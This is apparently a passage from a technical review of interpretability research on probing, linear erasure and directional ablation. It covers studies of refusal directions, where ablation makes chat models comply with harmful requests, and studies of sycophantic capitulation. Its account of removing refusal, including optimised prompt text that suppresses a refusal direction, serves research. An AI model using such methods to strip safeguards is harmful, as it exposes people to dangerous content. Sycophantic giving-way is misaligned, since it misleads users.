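Jiang trained small four-layer networks of five kinds on each puzzle. These included a transformer and Mamba, which updates a running state instead of using attention. Jiang trained each of the 15 combinations of network and puzzle four times. The probes predicted the quantity the model had to report, so a model that solves the puzzle must compute that quantity somewhere.

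The refit check trains a new probe on the ablated activations. For a transformer on brackets, probe accuracy was 1.000 both before the ablation and after refitting. For Mamba on parity, it went from 0.987 to 0.988. In 58 of the 60 runs, the new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy.

After the ablation, a linear probe could still recover the quantity on all three tasks, so the change in accuracy does not show whether the models needed it. On parity and permutation, the models lost between 0 and 4.9% of their accuracy, which many researchers would take as a sign that they did not use the quantity. On brackets, the transformer lost almost a third of its accuracy, which many would take as a sign that it did.

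Jiang gives the example of an activation that stores a quantity y twice, h = (y, y). If the probe reads the first coordinate, ablating its direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y from the second. The behaviour disappears if later layers use the first coordinate and survives if they use the second.

The difference in means would have erased both copies. If y is 0 or 1, the class means are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so r = (1, 1)/√2, and

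h − r(r·h) = (y, y) − (y, y) = (0, 0)

A logistic regression with a penalty on large weights would also pass this test, because the penalty is smallest when the two copies have equal weights. It fails when one copy is noisier, because the best probe then gives the noisier copy less weight. Ablating the probe's direction therefore leaves part of the gap between the class means, as in the earlier two-coordinate illustration.

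Jiang instead erased whole subspaces with INLP and compared the damage with that from random subspaces of the same size. The measure is the relative drop,

(accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

which is 1 when the model falls to guessing. On parity and permutation, the drop was between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of ten combinations, while random subspaces cost at most 0.04. The models had needed the information that single-direction ablation suggested they ignored. In one Mamba run on parity, however, INLP reduced the probe to chance after 23 directions and the model lost no accuracy. That model evidently did not need the quantity in linear form at that layer, even though a probe had read it there.

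Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, on parity. Erasing up to 256 of their 768 dimensions produced relative accuracy drops of 0.71 and 0.89, while erasing random subspaces produced drops of 0.024 and 0.013. With a drop of 0.89, a model that started at 99% accuracy would end near 55%, where guessing gives 50%. On brackets, the comparison was much less clear for Pythia, because erasing random subspaces also produced a drop of 0.42.

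These erasures were often incomplete, and the probe fell to chance in only 4 of the 16 pretrained runs. Jiang therefore treats the drops as lower bounds on the drop that full erasure would cause. The drops could also be too large. Kumar and colleagues showed that repeated projection can destroy features that merely correlate with the target, and a random subspace does not control for that. Restoring the correct labels, as in amnesic probing, would help to separate this damage from the effect of removing the target itself.

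Ablating only at the layer where the probe is most accurate can also produce a false negative. In Pythia-160M on brackets, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, the model's last, but ablating its direction reduced performance most at layer 7, where it fell by 30 percentage points. In Mamba-130M, ablation at the probe's most accurate layer lowered performance by less than 1 point, compared with 46 points four layers earlier.

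Jiang's figures should not be applied directly to refusal and sycophancy, because the models were small and the puzzles have exact answers that the models must track from one token to the next. The ablations also used logistic-regression directions, one layer at a time. Arditi and colleagues made a stronger edit by ablating difference-in-means directions at every layer, but the erasure theorem covers only the layer and token position where they computed the means.

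The logic does carry over, and it matters most when an ablation fails to change the behaviour. If ablating a direction reduces refusals, that counts as silencing and shows that refusal depended on something along the direction, even if a new probe can still read the information. If capitulation persists after a logistic probe's direction is ablated, the result is uninformative until refitting a probe on the ablated activations shows that the information is gone.

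### Self-repair

Even complete removal at one point can leave the behaviour intact if the rest of the model compensates. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) reported an early case in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to", the model predicts "Anna". A few attention heads, the units that copy information between tokens, supply the name. Disabling all of them reduced the model's preference for the right name by only 5%, because eight other heads took over. The paper suggested that GPT-2 had learned to compensate from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

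McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt. They then measured the change in the top answer's logit, which is its score before conversion to probabilities. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, later layers made up for about 70% of the drop in that logit. A later attention layer contributed more to the answer, and later MLP layers, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less.

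Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the test to single attention heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as the gap between the change in the output and the change in what the head itself contributes:

self-repair = Δlogit − Δdirect effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and disabling it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the contribution removed.

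Part of the repair was a side effect of rescaling. Before producing its output, a model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Disabling a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains becomes larger. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this rescaling, and a small set of neurons accounts for much of the rest. For example, if a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, disabling the head also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

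Both studies disabled whole heads or layers and measured the score of a single next token. McGrath and colleagues left open whether models also repair the loss of a feature, but the recovery of part-of-speech information in BERT suggests that they can. Directional ablation at every layer prevents later layers from writing back along r, but those layers can still write the same information along other directions.

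### Ablation as a dose

The cancelling neuron was already active before anyone disabled the head. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) show in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that such opposition is common in normal operation. In five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to reverse part of the previous layer's output, with an average cosine of about −0.2 between the two outputs. The correction grows and shrinks with the previous layer's output, so weakening one layer also weakens the opposition to it. GPT-2 does not show this pattern, so the pattern cannot explain the backup heads found there.

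Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is the release of opposition that was already present. They gave four chat models pairs of statements that differ in one fact, and asked whether each was true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set these neurons to a range of values and expressed each value v as a dose:

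λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is the partner statement's activation minus the original's. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the statements, and −1 sets the activation to its value on the partner statement.

Setting a neuron to zero can produce almost any dose. If its activation is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one, then the midpoint m is 4, the difference Δ is −2, and zero corresponds to a dose of −4. Zeroing this neuron pushes it far past its value for a false statement instead of just removing the signal.

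Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much 81 later components contributed to the correct verdict at each dose. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a sloping line between −1 and +1:

contribution = own + γλ

Of these, 52 had a negative slope, so their contribution rises as the signal weakens. Suppose such a component has own = 0 and γ = −0.5. It contributes −0.5 in the intact model, 0 at the neutral dose and +0.5 at full reversal. The apparent repair is therefore 0.5 at the neutral dose and 1.0 at full reversal, although the same linear rule produces all three values. Straight lines fitted at three doses predicted the response at two others with a median error of 9% of the response's range. A backup that switched on only after a loss would instead produce a flat line followed by a rise.

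This supports the account for true-or-false verdicts read at a single token, but it does not establish that all self-repair works this way. Three of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test on the GPT-2 name task did not follow the rule. They chose the 81 components for their links to words about truth, so the share with negative slopes may not be typical.

Directional ablation sets a component to zero, so the same formula applies to it. In the earlier illustration, harmless prompts had mean activation (2, −3) and harmful prompts (3, 0), and the model kept refusing after ablation. With these class means as the pair, setting the component to zero gives a harmful prompt a dose of 0.4, so the ablation stopped short of the neutral point. Computing the dose before an experiment shows whether ablation will undershoot or push activations outside their normal range.

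### Taking a truth probe apart

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that was accurate and had a measurable causal effect. They instructed Google's open model Gemma-2-9B to judge factual statements deceptively. A truth direction at layer 20 separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Projecting that direction out flipped the model's answer on 18.1% of statements.

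The direction comes from regressing the activations on the labels, which matches the difference in means when the data are balanced. Projecting it out should therefore have removed most of the linear information about truth at that layer. An AUROC near 1 is compatible with a flip rate of 18%, because the direction can closely track whether a statement is true while the answer depends mostly on something else.

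Tiwari and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder to divide the direction's effect among 16,384 learned features. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe's direction, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each one. The two top-100 lists had only 12 features in common. Removing different sets of 16 features gave these results:

| Removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
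| The whole truth direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features high on both rankings | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

The 16 shared features reproduced two thirds of the full direction's effect. They accounted for 5.7% of the activation's length, compared with 13.9% for the features most aligned with the probe, so the size of the edit does not explain the difference in effect. Alignment with the probe was a poor way to choose features because it ignores how strongly each one is active. A learned mask used both alignment and activation to choose another set, which flipped 17.6%.

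Removing more features did not always increase the flip rate. It reached 31% with 96 shared features removed and fell to 10% with 126, because the last ones pushed the answer the other way. An experiment that tries only one set size could produce either result.

In a sample of 800 statements, accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the flips did not make the model more honest. The model changed 86 answers from True to False and 4 from False to True. These counts exaggerate the imbalance because the model had originally answered True to 710 of the statements. It flipped 12% of its True answers and 4% of its False ones.

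Tiwari and colleagues also explain why they did not analyse a logistic-regression probe. Its training accuracy stayed at 98% or higher for every penalty they tried, but under the strongest penalty its 30 most heavily weighted features had almost nothing in common with those of the unpenalised probe. Two researchers could therefore train equally accurate probes on the same data, ablate different directions and reach different conclusions. The experiments cover one model, one layer and single-word answers.

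### Controls for a silencing claim

The first check is to train a new probe after the ablation, because the other controls cannot show necessity if the information is still there. The new probe should be tested on held-out prompts, and a second probe trained on shuffled labels gives an empirical chance level. The new probe's input should also be the same vector that the ablation edits. For Pythia models, Jiang found that a standard software library returns the last layer's activations after normalisation, while an ablation acts before it. Repeating the check at later layers can show whether the model has rebuilt the information.

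| Behaviour after ablation | New probe | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Persists | Accurate | Nothing about necessity, because the information is still readable |
| Persists | At chance | The model did not need the information in linear form there, or it rebuilt it later |
| Drops | Accurate | The behaviour depended on the ablated component, but the information remains |
| Drops | At chance | The model may have needed the information, if the other controls rule out general damage |

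Ablating random directions tests whether any edit would have had the same effect. A typical random direction carries little of the activations' variance, so ablating it barely changes them and makes a weak comparison. Jiang therefore drew 10,000 random directions and kept the 200 whose variance was closest to that of the probe's direction. Even if ablating the probe's direction has a larger effect than ablating any of N random ones, the p-value can't be lower than 1/(N + 1), which is 0.005 for 200 directions but 0.09 for ten.

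A fluency check distinguishes silencing the behaviour from damaging the model's output. Tiwari and colleagues counted the share of outputs that were still "True" or "False", which was 100%, and measured how much the next-token probabilities had changed. For longer answers, a judge needs to assess the text itself. Tests of sycophancy also need to check the model's first answers, because an ablation that damages the model's knowledge will lower the capitulation rate even if the model gives way as easily as before.

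Confidence intervals should account for the same prompts being run with and without the ablation. Suppose refusals fall from 90 to 80 out of 100. If ten prompts changed from refusal to an answer and none changed the other way, the 95% interval for the drop is about 4 to 16 percentage points. If twenty changed from refusal to an answer and ten changed the other way, the drop is the same size but the interval includes zero. An ablation with no observed effect also needs an interval, because no changes in 100 prompts is compatible with a true rate of change of up to about 3%.

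Variation between training runs adds to this uncertainty. Jiang's relative drop of 0.71 for Pythia on parity is an average over four runs with a standard deviation of 0.35, so the 95% interval starts at about 0.15. That lower bound is well above the 0.024 for random subspaces, but the size of the effect remains largely uncertain.

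## Ablation experiments on refusal

Directional ablation has silenced refusal more clearly than any other behaviour. Arditi and colleagues showed the effect in 13 chat models, and later studies have found limits to it. The outcome depends on the direction ablated, the kind of refusal, the model, and how the responses are scored.

### The founding experiment

The 13 models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, Arditi and colleagues recorded activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They computed the difference in mean activation between the two sets at every layer, for each of the formatting tokens that follow the instruction. A 32-layer model with five such tokens yields 160 candidate directions.

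They compared the candidates on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. The chosen direction had to reduce refusals of harmful requests when ablated and cause refusals of harmless requests when added, while otherwise changing the model's behaviour as little as possible.

The final tests used new prompts. The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench. Ablating the chosen direction at every layer and token position lowered the refusal rates, and the separate classifier for harmful content rated more of the responses unsafe. Adding the direction only at the layer it came from made the models refuse harmless instructions.

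The selection step limits what the result shows about probes, though it does not make the result circular, because the test prompts were new. Someone building a monitor picks the layer and token where the probe predicts best, as Tsatsos did with the layer, whereas Arditi and colleagues picked theirs by the effect on the model's responses. Their experiment shows that each model has at least one difference-in-means direction that controls refusal, but not that ablating the direction of the most accurate probe would have the same effect.

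Later work suggests that the choice of direction matters. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that in many models, especially the Qwen 2.5 family, ablating most difference-in-means candidates caused side effects too large for the ablation to count as a success. The direction of a trained classifier can also lie far from the difference in means. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, trained a support vector machine to separate harmful from neutral prompts in Gemma-2-9B. Its direction had a cosine of 0.68 with the difference in means, so by the formula in the theory section, ablating it would leave 54% of the mean gap. They did not run that ablation, and they had only ten training prompts per class in a space of 3,584 dimensions. More data might bring the two directions closer.

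Arditi and colleagues contrasted harmful with harmless instructions. The models refused nearly all of the harmful ones and answered nearly all of the harmless ones, so the difference in mean activations between the two groups mixes the harmfulness of the request with the decision to refuse it.

Ablation that silences refusal in one setting may also fail to do so in another. On 159 requests from HarmBench, another benchmark, the ablated Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% when it had no system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) but only 22.6% with its default one, so it could still refuse most of these requests without the ablated direction. The ablated Qwen 7B complied with 74.8% without a system prompt and 79.2% with its default one. Llama 2's default system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but further tests suggested that its content does not fully explain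 the difference.

### Different kinds of refusal

Chat models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm, such as when a user asks for something the model cannot do or leaves out information it needs. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for incomplete or unsupported requests.

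Steering along any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. Stronger steering made the model refuse both more of the prompts it should refuse and more benign prompts.

Removing the safety direction at every layer nearly eliminated refusals of benign prompts and sharply reduced safety refusals, but it left a refusal rate of about 0.3 to 0.5 in the four categories unrelated to safety. Joad and colleagues had balanced their test set so that the unedited model refused exactly half of the prompts it should refuse. If that balance holds within each category, a rate of 0.5 means the ablation had no effect there.

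This result is unsurprising given the angles between the directions. If the safety direction has a cosine of 0.5 with another category's mean gap, ablating it leaves 75% of that gap. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories suppressed refusal much more broadly. This suggests that the categories share one component and that some also have their own. Similarly, sparse autoencoders learned a core set of features that were active across categories, along with many specialised ones.

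Arditi and colleagues tested only requests for harmful content, so their result covers one kind of refusal. A monitor trained on safety refusals may read a direction that is largely unrelated to a model's refusal to answer ambiguous questions.

### Cones of refusal directions

More than one direction can control even safety refusals. Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient descent, rather than class means, to search for directions that cause refusals when added and stop them when ablated, while leaving responses to harmless requests unchanged.

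The search turned up whole regions of such directions, which the paper calls concept cones. An N-dimensional cone consists of every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with all λ ≥ 0

where the b's are perpendicular unit vectors. In two dimensions, the cone is the quarter of the plane between b₁ and b₂. To test a cone, Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 directions from it and ablated each one separately. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. The least effective directions in a cone became much weaker as its dimension grew, and this happened sooner in smaller models.

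The basis vectors of a cone are perpendicular, so two directions can have a cosine of zero and both control refusal. A low cosine between a probe's direction and Arditi's is therefore not enough to predict that ablating the probe's direction will fail to stop refusal.

Perpendicular directions need not act independently, though. If r and v are perpendicular, removing v from an activation leaves the reading along r unchanged at that point:

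r·(x − v(v·x)) = r·x

Later layers then compute their outputs from the edited activation, which can change the component of those outputs along r. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating a trained direction weakened the difference-in-means direction perpendicular to it in later layers, and vice versa. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore searched for pairs of directions that met a stricter condition than perpendicularity. Ablating either direction had to leave the cosine between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer.

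Several directions in each model came close to meeting this condition, and ablating any one of them reduced refusal far more than ablating a random direction. Each successive direction found had a smaller effect than the one before. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several directions together had a larger effect than ablating one, and ablating four or more reduced refusal more than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers did not increase the effect in this way.

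A sum with a threshold would fit this pattern better than a set of backups, because removing one signal would change nothing if another could fully replace it. Suppose that three signals each contribute 1 and the model refuses when the total exceeds 2.5. Removing any one of them then stops the refusal. A successful ablation would then show that refusal depended on the ablated direction, but other directions may matter just as much.

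The team tested whether a prompt can move activations along the directions the optimiser found, or whether only an experimenter's intervention can. They optimised text to append to harmful prompts, and found text that greatly reduced how strongly the activations expressed one of the independent directions. Inputs can therefore move activations along that direction, though ordinary prompts may not. The searches for the directions all used the same target responses, which the team had generated by intervening on the difference-in-means direction, so the directions may have more in common than the independence test indicates.

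Ablating the trained directions also harmed other performance less. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Gemma 2 2B scored 55.8 unedited, 47.8 after ablation of the difference in means and 51.4 after ablation of a trained direction. Averaged over seven models, the drop was 40% smaller with the trained directions. Part of the damage from the usual difference-in-means ablation thus seems to come from removing features that refusal does not depend on.

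### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) addressed the ambiguity in Arditi's labels by computing separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Activations cluster by harmfulness at the last token of the instruction and by refusal at the last token of the whole prompt. The difference in means at the first position gives the harmfulness direction, and the difference at the second gives the refusal direction. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions is only about 0.1.

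Steering along either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone cannot distinguish the two directions. Zhao and colleagues therefore devised a task in which recognising harm and sounding like a refusal lead to opposite answers. They added a question to each request asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.

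For a request to make a cake, the normal answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", as if the model now classified the request as harmful, while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, the normal answer is "Certainly", and either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed it to "No". The harmless requests are therefore clearer evidence that the two directions differ.

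A commenter on the summary by Zhao and colleagues objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level, by making the model produce words that express refusal in context. If so, the direction controls the form of a response more directly than any judgement behind it.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) later repeated the test, with mixed results. Adding a harmfulness direction reversed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reversed 23% at first, but none in a repeat that matched the size of the intervention and included a random direction for comparison. The study's causal evidence therefore comes from the Qwen model.

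Within the same model, the direction that detects harmful requests can differ from the direction that controls refusal. Some jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safeguards, lower the reading for refusal while the reading for harmfulness stays high. A harmfulness probe can then correctly identify the request as harmful even though the model answers it.

When the harmfulness and refusal directions have a cosine of 0.1, ablating the harmfulness direction leaves 99% of any mean gap that lies along the refusal direction. Refusal could still fall if it depends on the model's representation of harmfulness. If refusal persists, the result is evidence only against the claim that the probe's direction drives refusal, and the probe may still detect harm accurately. *HARC* (2026) treats the separation between the two directions as a weakness in current models and proposes a fine-tuning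 method that couples them.

### Moral knowledge after ablation

Reblitz-Richardson also tested whether removing refusal removes a model's ability to tell right from wrong. The study ablated a difference-in-means refusal direction in three chat models. Before and after ablation, it measured each model's refusal rate on harmful requests, the accuracy of newly trained linear probes for moral content, and the model's accuracy on 48 forced-choice questions about moral scenarios.

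| Model | Refusal rate | Moral-content probes | Moral judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.575 → 0.000 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.75 → 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 → 0.000 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.875 → 0.812 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.900 → 0.475 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.75 → 0.604 |

Ablating the refusal direction eliminated refusal in OLMo and Qwen, and changed their moral judgement no more than random ablations did. In Llama, it only halved refusal, yet the model got seven more of the 48 moral questions wrong. Random ablations of the same size left Llama's accuracy at about 0.747, and ablating an unrelated direction, which represents the assistant's tone of voice, left it at 0.75. Llama's loss of moral judgement was not a by-product of lost refusals, because at half strength the refusal ablation had already lowered its moral accuracy by 8 percentage points while its refusal rate was still 0.90.

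The probes did not detect any of this. In Llama, they classified moral content perfectly both before and after an edit that damaged the model's ability to answer moral questions, so the information was still readable but the model used it less well. The classification task may also be too easy to reveal a small loss, since the probes already scored 1.0 before the edit. These probes were for moral content, so they cannot replace a check that refits a probe for refusal or harmfulness. The study does not show whether a new probe could still identify the requests that the unedited model would have refused.

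To find out what refusal depends on, Reblitz-Richardson swapped activations between matched harmful and harmless requests in OLMo. A full swap shifted the model's readings along both a refusal direction and a direction for moral judgement. Swapping only the 16 main directions for moral content reproduced 66% of the full effect on the judgement reading but only 24% of the effect on the refusal reading. Swapping a single harmfulness direction reproduced 33% of the refusal effect. Refusal in OLMo thus seems to depend more on a narrow signal of harm than on moral content in general. However, the study used only 42 pairs of requests, and the confidence interval for the difference between judgement and refusal includes zero.

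In Llama, the corresponding figures for moral directions were 79% for judgement and 85% for refusal. If Llama's refusals draw on broad moral content, the refusal direction should contain some of it, which would explain why ablating that direction impaired moral judgement.

A simpler possible explanation for the incomplete silencing in Llama is that other layers could still supply the refusal direction. In this comparison, Reblitz-Richardson prevented only one layer from writing along that direction, whereas Arditi and colleagues removed it at every layer. The 0.475 figure is therefore weak evidence that refusal in Llama needs more than one direction.

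Another experiment in the study shows how much the form of the ablation matters. Reblitz-Richardson projected the refusal direction out of OLMo's whole residual stream after layer 16, at every token position. Refusals rose from 62 to 78 out of 100, with the model newly refusing 33 requests and no longer refusing 17. Ablating five random directions changed no decisions. Removing the refusal direction at one layer therefore affected the behaviour but did not silence it. Later layers could write along the direction again, and the rise in refusals is compatible with the affine account, in which a component of zero does not necessarily mean the absence of refusal.

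### Reasoning models

The models in Arditi's experiment start their response immediately after the prompt, so whether they refuse or answer must be determined by then. A reasoning model first writes out its reasoning in a chain of thought, which can run to many sentences, and the outcome may be determined at any point in it. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four open reasoning models in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*

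They first measured how much the chain of thought influences the outcome. For each of 1,946 prompts, they generated five chains of thought and five responses from each chain, and a judge model scored every response from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If the decision came before the reasoning, scores would vary as much within one chain as across all five. If the chain determined the outcome, scores would differ only between chains. For example, if a prompt had two chains and every response scored 0 after one and 1 after the other, the standard deviation would be 0.5 over the whole prompt and zero within each chain.

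Holding the chain of thought fixed substantially reduced the variation in all four models. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the average standard deviation within a chain was only 0.003. For a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained on that larger model's outputs, the opening sentence often determined whether it complied. For one prompt, two openings that paraphrased the same request led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome emerged more gradually.

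Yamaguchi and colleagues then computed difference-in-means directions from prompts that each model consistently refused and prompts it consistently answered. They therefore labelled prompts by the model's behaviour, not by harmfulness as in the founding experiment. They took activations either from the end of the prompt or from the whole chain of thought. Ablation increased compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered the model's score on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30% of its original value.

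That loss of reasoning ability makes a drop in refusal harder to interpret. A model that reasons less well may misclassify a harmful request as harmless, even if the ablation leaves the refusal mechanism intact. A researcher who claims that ablation silences refusal in a reasoning model has to show that refusal drops by more than this general damage would explain.

Reblitz-Richardson obtained a more negative result on GPT-OSS-20B. Ablating a direction taken from the end of the prompt reversed only 4% of refusals, and ablating one from the last token of the chain of thought reversed none. Ablating a direction averaged over the chain of thought removed 88% of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent. Without a coherence check, this would have looked like near-complete silencing. The two studies used different prompts and directions, so it is unclear why one found more compliance in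 this model than the other.

Written reasoning may protect refusal from ablation. Once a model writes that a request is unacceptable, that sentence stays in its context, and later computation can use it through directions that the researcher did not ablate. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) examines this possibility by steering the distilled Llama model with its original chain of thought, with a chain that the model rewrites during steering, and with none. According to the paper's subtitle, the chain of thought disrupts simple steering of refusal.

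### Changed wording without changed substance

Phrase matching can overstate how much an ablation silences refusal when a model drops its stock refusal phrases but still withholds what the user asked for. Two experiments that ablated parts of a model other than a single direction show how large this overstatement can be.

In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) switched off about 50 neurons in a model's MLP layers, 0.014% of the total. On 520 harmful prompts, this changed the format of 80% of the responses. Only three responses complied with the harmful request, all with disclaimers. The neurons controlled which template the model used to refuse, but had almost no influence on whether it refused.

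The team had chosen these neurons by their influence on the first word of the response, measured as the model's average score for openings such as "Sorry" minus its average score for openings such as "Sure". In unedited models, the sign of this difference correctly predicted whether the model would refuse on 94% to 100% of harmful prompts. Yet the neurons chosen this way mostly control wording, much as an accurate probe can yield a direction that does not control the behaviour.

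Khindkar and Povarova asked Gemma-2-9B for its hidden instructions, which it normally declines to reveal, and ablated 250 sparse autoencoder features associated with such prompts. They scored the responses with both a phrase-based classifier and a judge model, which sorted them into formal refusals, deflections that change the subject or the framing, and neither.

| Score on 20 prompts | Before | After |
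|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based refusal rate | 100% | 35% |
| Judge: formal refusal | 65% | 40% |
| Judge: deflection | 35% | 50% |
| Judge: neither | 0% | 10% |

The phrase-based rate fell by 65 percentage points, but the judge still counted 90% of the responses as refusals or deflections. Average compliance, scored separately from 0 to 5, rose by only 0.20, with a confidence interval that includes zero. But if the model had no hidden instructions to reveal, it could not have scored much higher even if it had stopped refusing.

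The discrepancy was smaller for harmful requests. After features associated with harm were ablated, the phrase-based refusal rate fell from 100% to 55%, while the judge counted 75% of responses as refusals or deflections. Compliance rose by 0.85 points, with an interval of 0.30 to 1.50. The ablation therefore reduced refusals, but by less than phrase matching indicated. How much less is uncertain, because each group had only 20 prompts.

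Steering can also change the wording of a refusal. Khindkar and Povarova took the difference between mean activations on harmful and neutral prompts and added it to the activations for questions about hidden instructions. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but it now described the questions as dangerous or illegal. Such vocabulary rose from 2.6 to 10.4 matches per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.2 for random directions of the same size. Joad and colleagues likewise found that their 11 directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse.

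For example, Reblitz-Richardson reports that in the single-layer test of directional ablation on OLMo, all 17 responses that stopped counting as refusals began with "Certainly, however" and then redirected the user. Judged by substance, that ablation may not have removed any refusals. The study's main comparison is better supported, because a separate measure of compliance with borderline requests also rose, from 0.75 to 1.00 in OLMo, 0.90 to 1.00 in Qwen and 0.70 to 0.95 in Llama.

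Changed wording does not explain the result of Arditi and colleagues either, because their content classifier also rated more responses unsafe after ablation.

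## Ablation and steering experiments on sycophancy

There is less evidence on sycophancy than on refusal. Most experiments steer along a direction without ablating it, so they test whether the direction is sufficient to produce sycophancy, but not whether it is necessary. The main ablation study of capitulation tested three models and found a clear effect in one.

### Accurate probes and weak steering

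Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied how often two small open models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, give in to a user's doubt. Each model answered questions from TruthfulQA, then answered again after the user challenged its answer. The sycophancy rate, the share of initially correct answers that became wrong after the challenge, was 40.7% in Gemma and 51.7% in Llama.

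The team trained logistic-regression probes to separate dialogues in which the model gave way from those in which it held firm. In Gemma, a probe on the residual stream at layer 15 was 99.6% accurate, and the best probe on MLP outputs reached 97.3%. Only a few single attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, yielded accurate probes.

The 99.6% probably measures how well the probes detect a capitulation the model has already written, rather than how well they predict one. The labelled examples are whole dialogues that include the model's second reply, and the paper does not state which token the probes read. In the paper's example pair, the question, the first answer and the user's objection are the same word for word, so the model's activations are identical until the second reply begins. Only a probe that reads the reply could tell the two dialogues apart.

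Genadi and colleagues then steered the model by adding a negative multiple of each probe's direction to the activations. When steering attention heads, they ranked the heads by probe accuracy and searched over how many to steer and how strongly.

| Steering | Gemma: accuracy after challenge | Gemma: sycophancy rate | Llama: accuracy after challenge | Llama: sycophancy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
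| None | 42.6% | 40.7% | 37.2% | 51.7% |
| Random directions, attention heads | 42.7% | 45.1% | 39.0% | 42.7% |
| Probe directions, MLP | 39.6% | 43.9% | 39.8% | 44.4% |
| Probe directions, residual stream | 46.9% | 41.2% | 39.0% | 44.2% |
| Probe directions, attention heads | 53.6% | 34.4% | 49.3% | 25.0% |

The residual-stream probe was almost perfectly accurate, but steering along its direction did not lower Gemma's sycophancy rate, and it lowered Llama's no more than steering along random directions did.

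Steering the attention heads worked better, but the rise in Gemma's accuracy from 42.6% to 53.6% overstates the effect on capitulation. A second answer can be right because the model kept a right answer or because it corrected a wrong one. The share of all questions on which Gemma kept a right answer is its first-answer accuracy times the share of those answers that survived:

without steering: 52.4% × (1 − 0.407) = 31.1%

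with steering: 54.8% × (1 − 0.344) = 35.9%

Only about 5 of the 11 points therefore come from keeping right answers. The other 6 come from correcting more wrong ones.

The Gemma result could also be chance. The reported percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, on which the two sycophancy rates would be 35 of 86 and 31 of 90. The fall in Llama is too large to be chance, and it clearly exceeds the fall with random directions. On two other sets of exam-style questions, MMLU and ARC, steering the heads lowered the sycophancy rate by 1 to 8 points.

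Genadi and colleagues suggest that attention heads work better because they carry information between tokens. While the model wrote its second answer, the heads with the most accurate probes attended mainly to the user's disagreement and the model's apology, so steering these heads may weaken the influence of both. Steering heads along a truthfulness direction from earlier work made the first and second answers more accurate but did not change the sycophancy rate. Factual inaccuracy alone therefore does not seem to explain why Gemma gives in when the user disagrees.

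### A capitulation direction that failed validation

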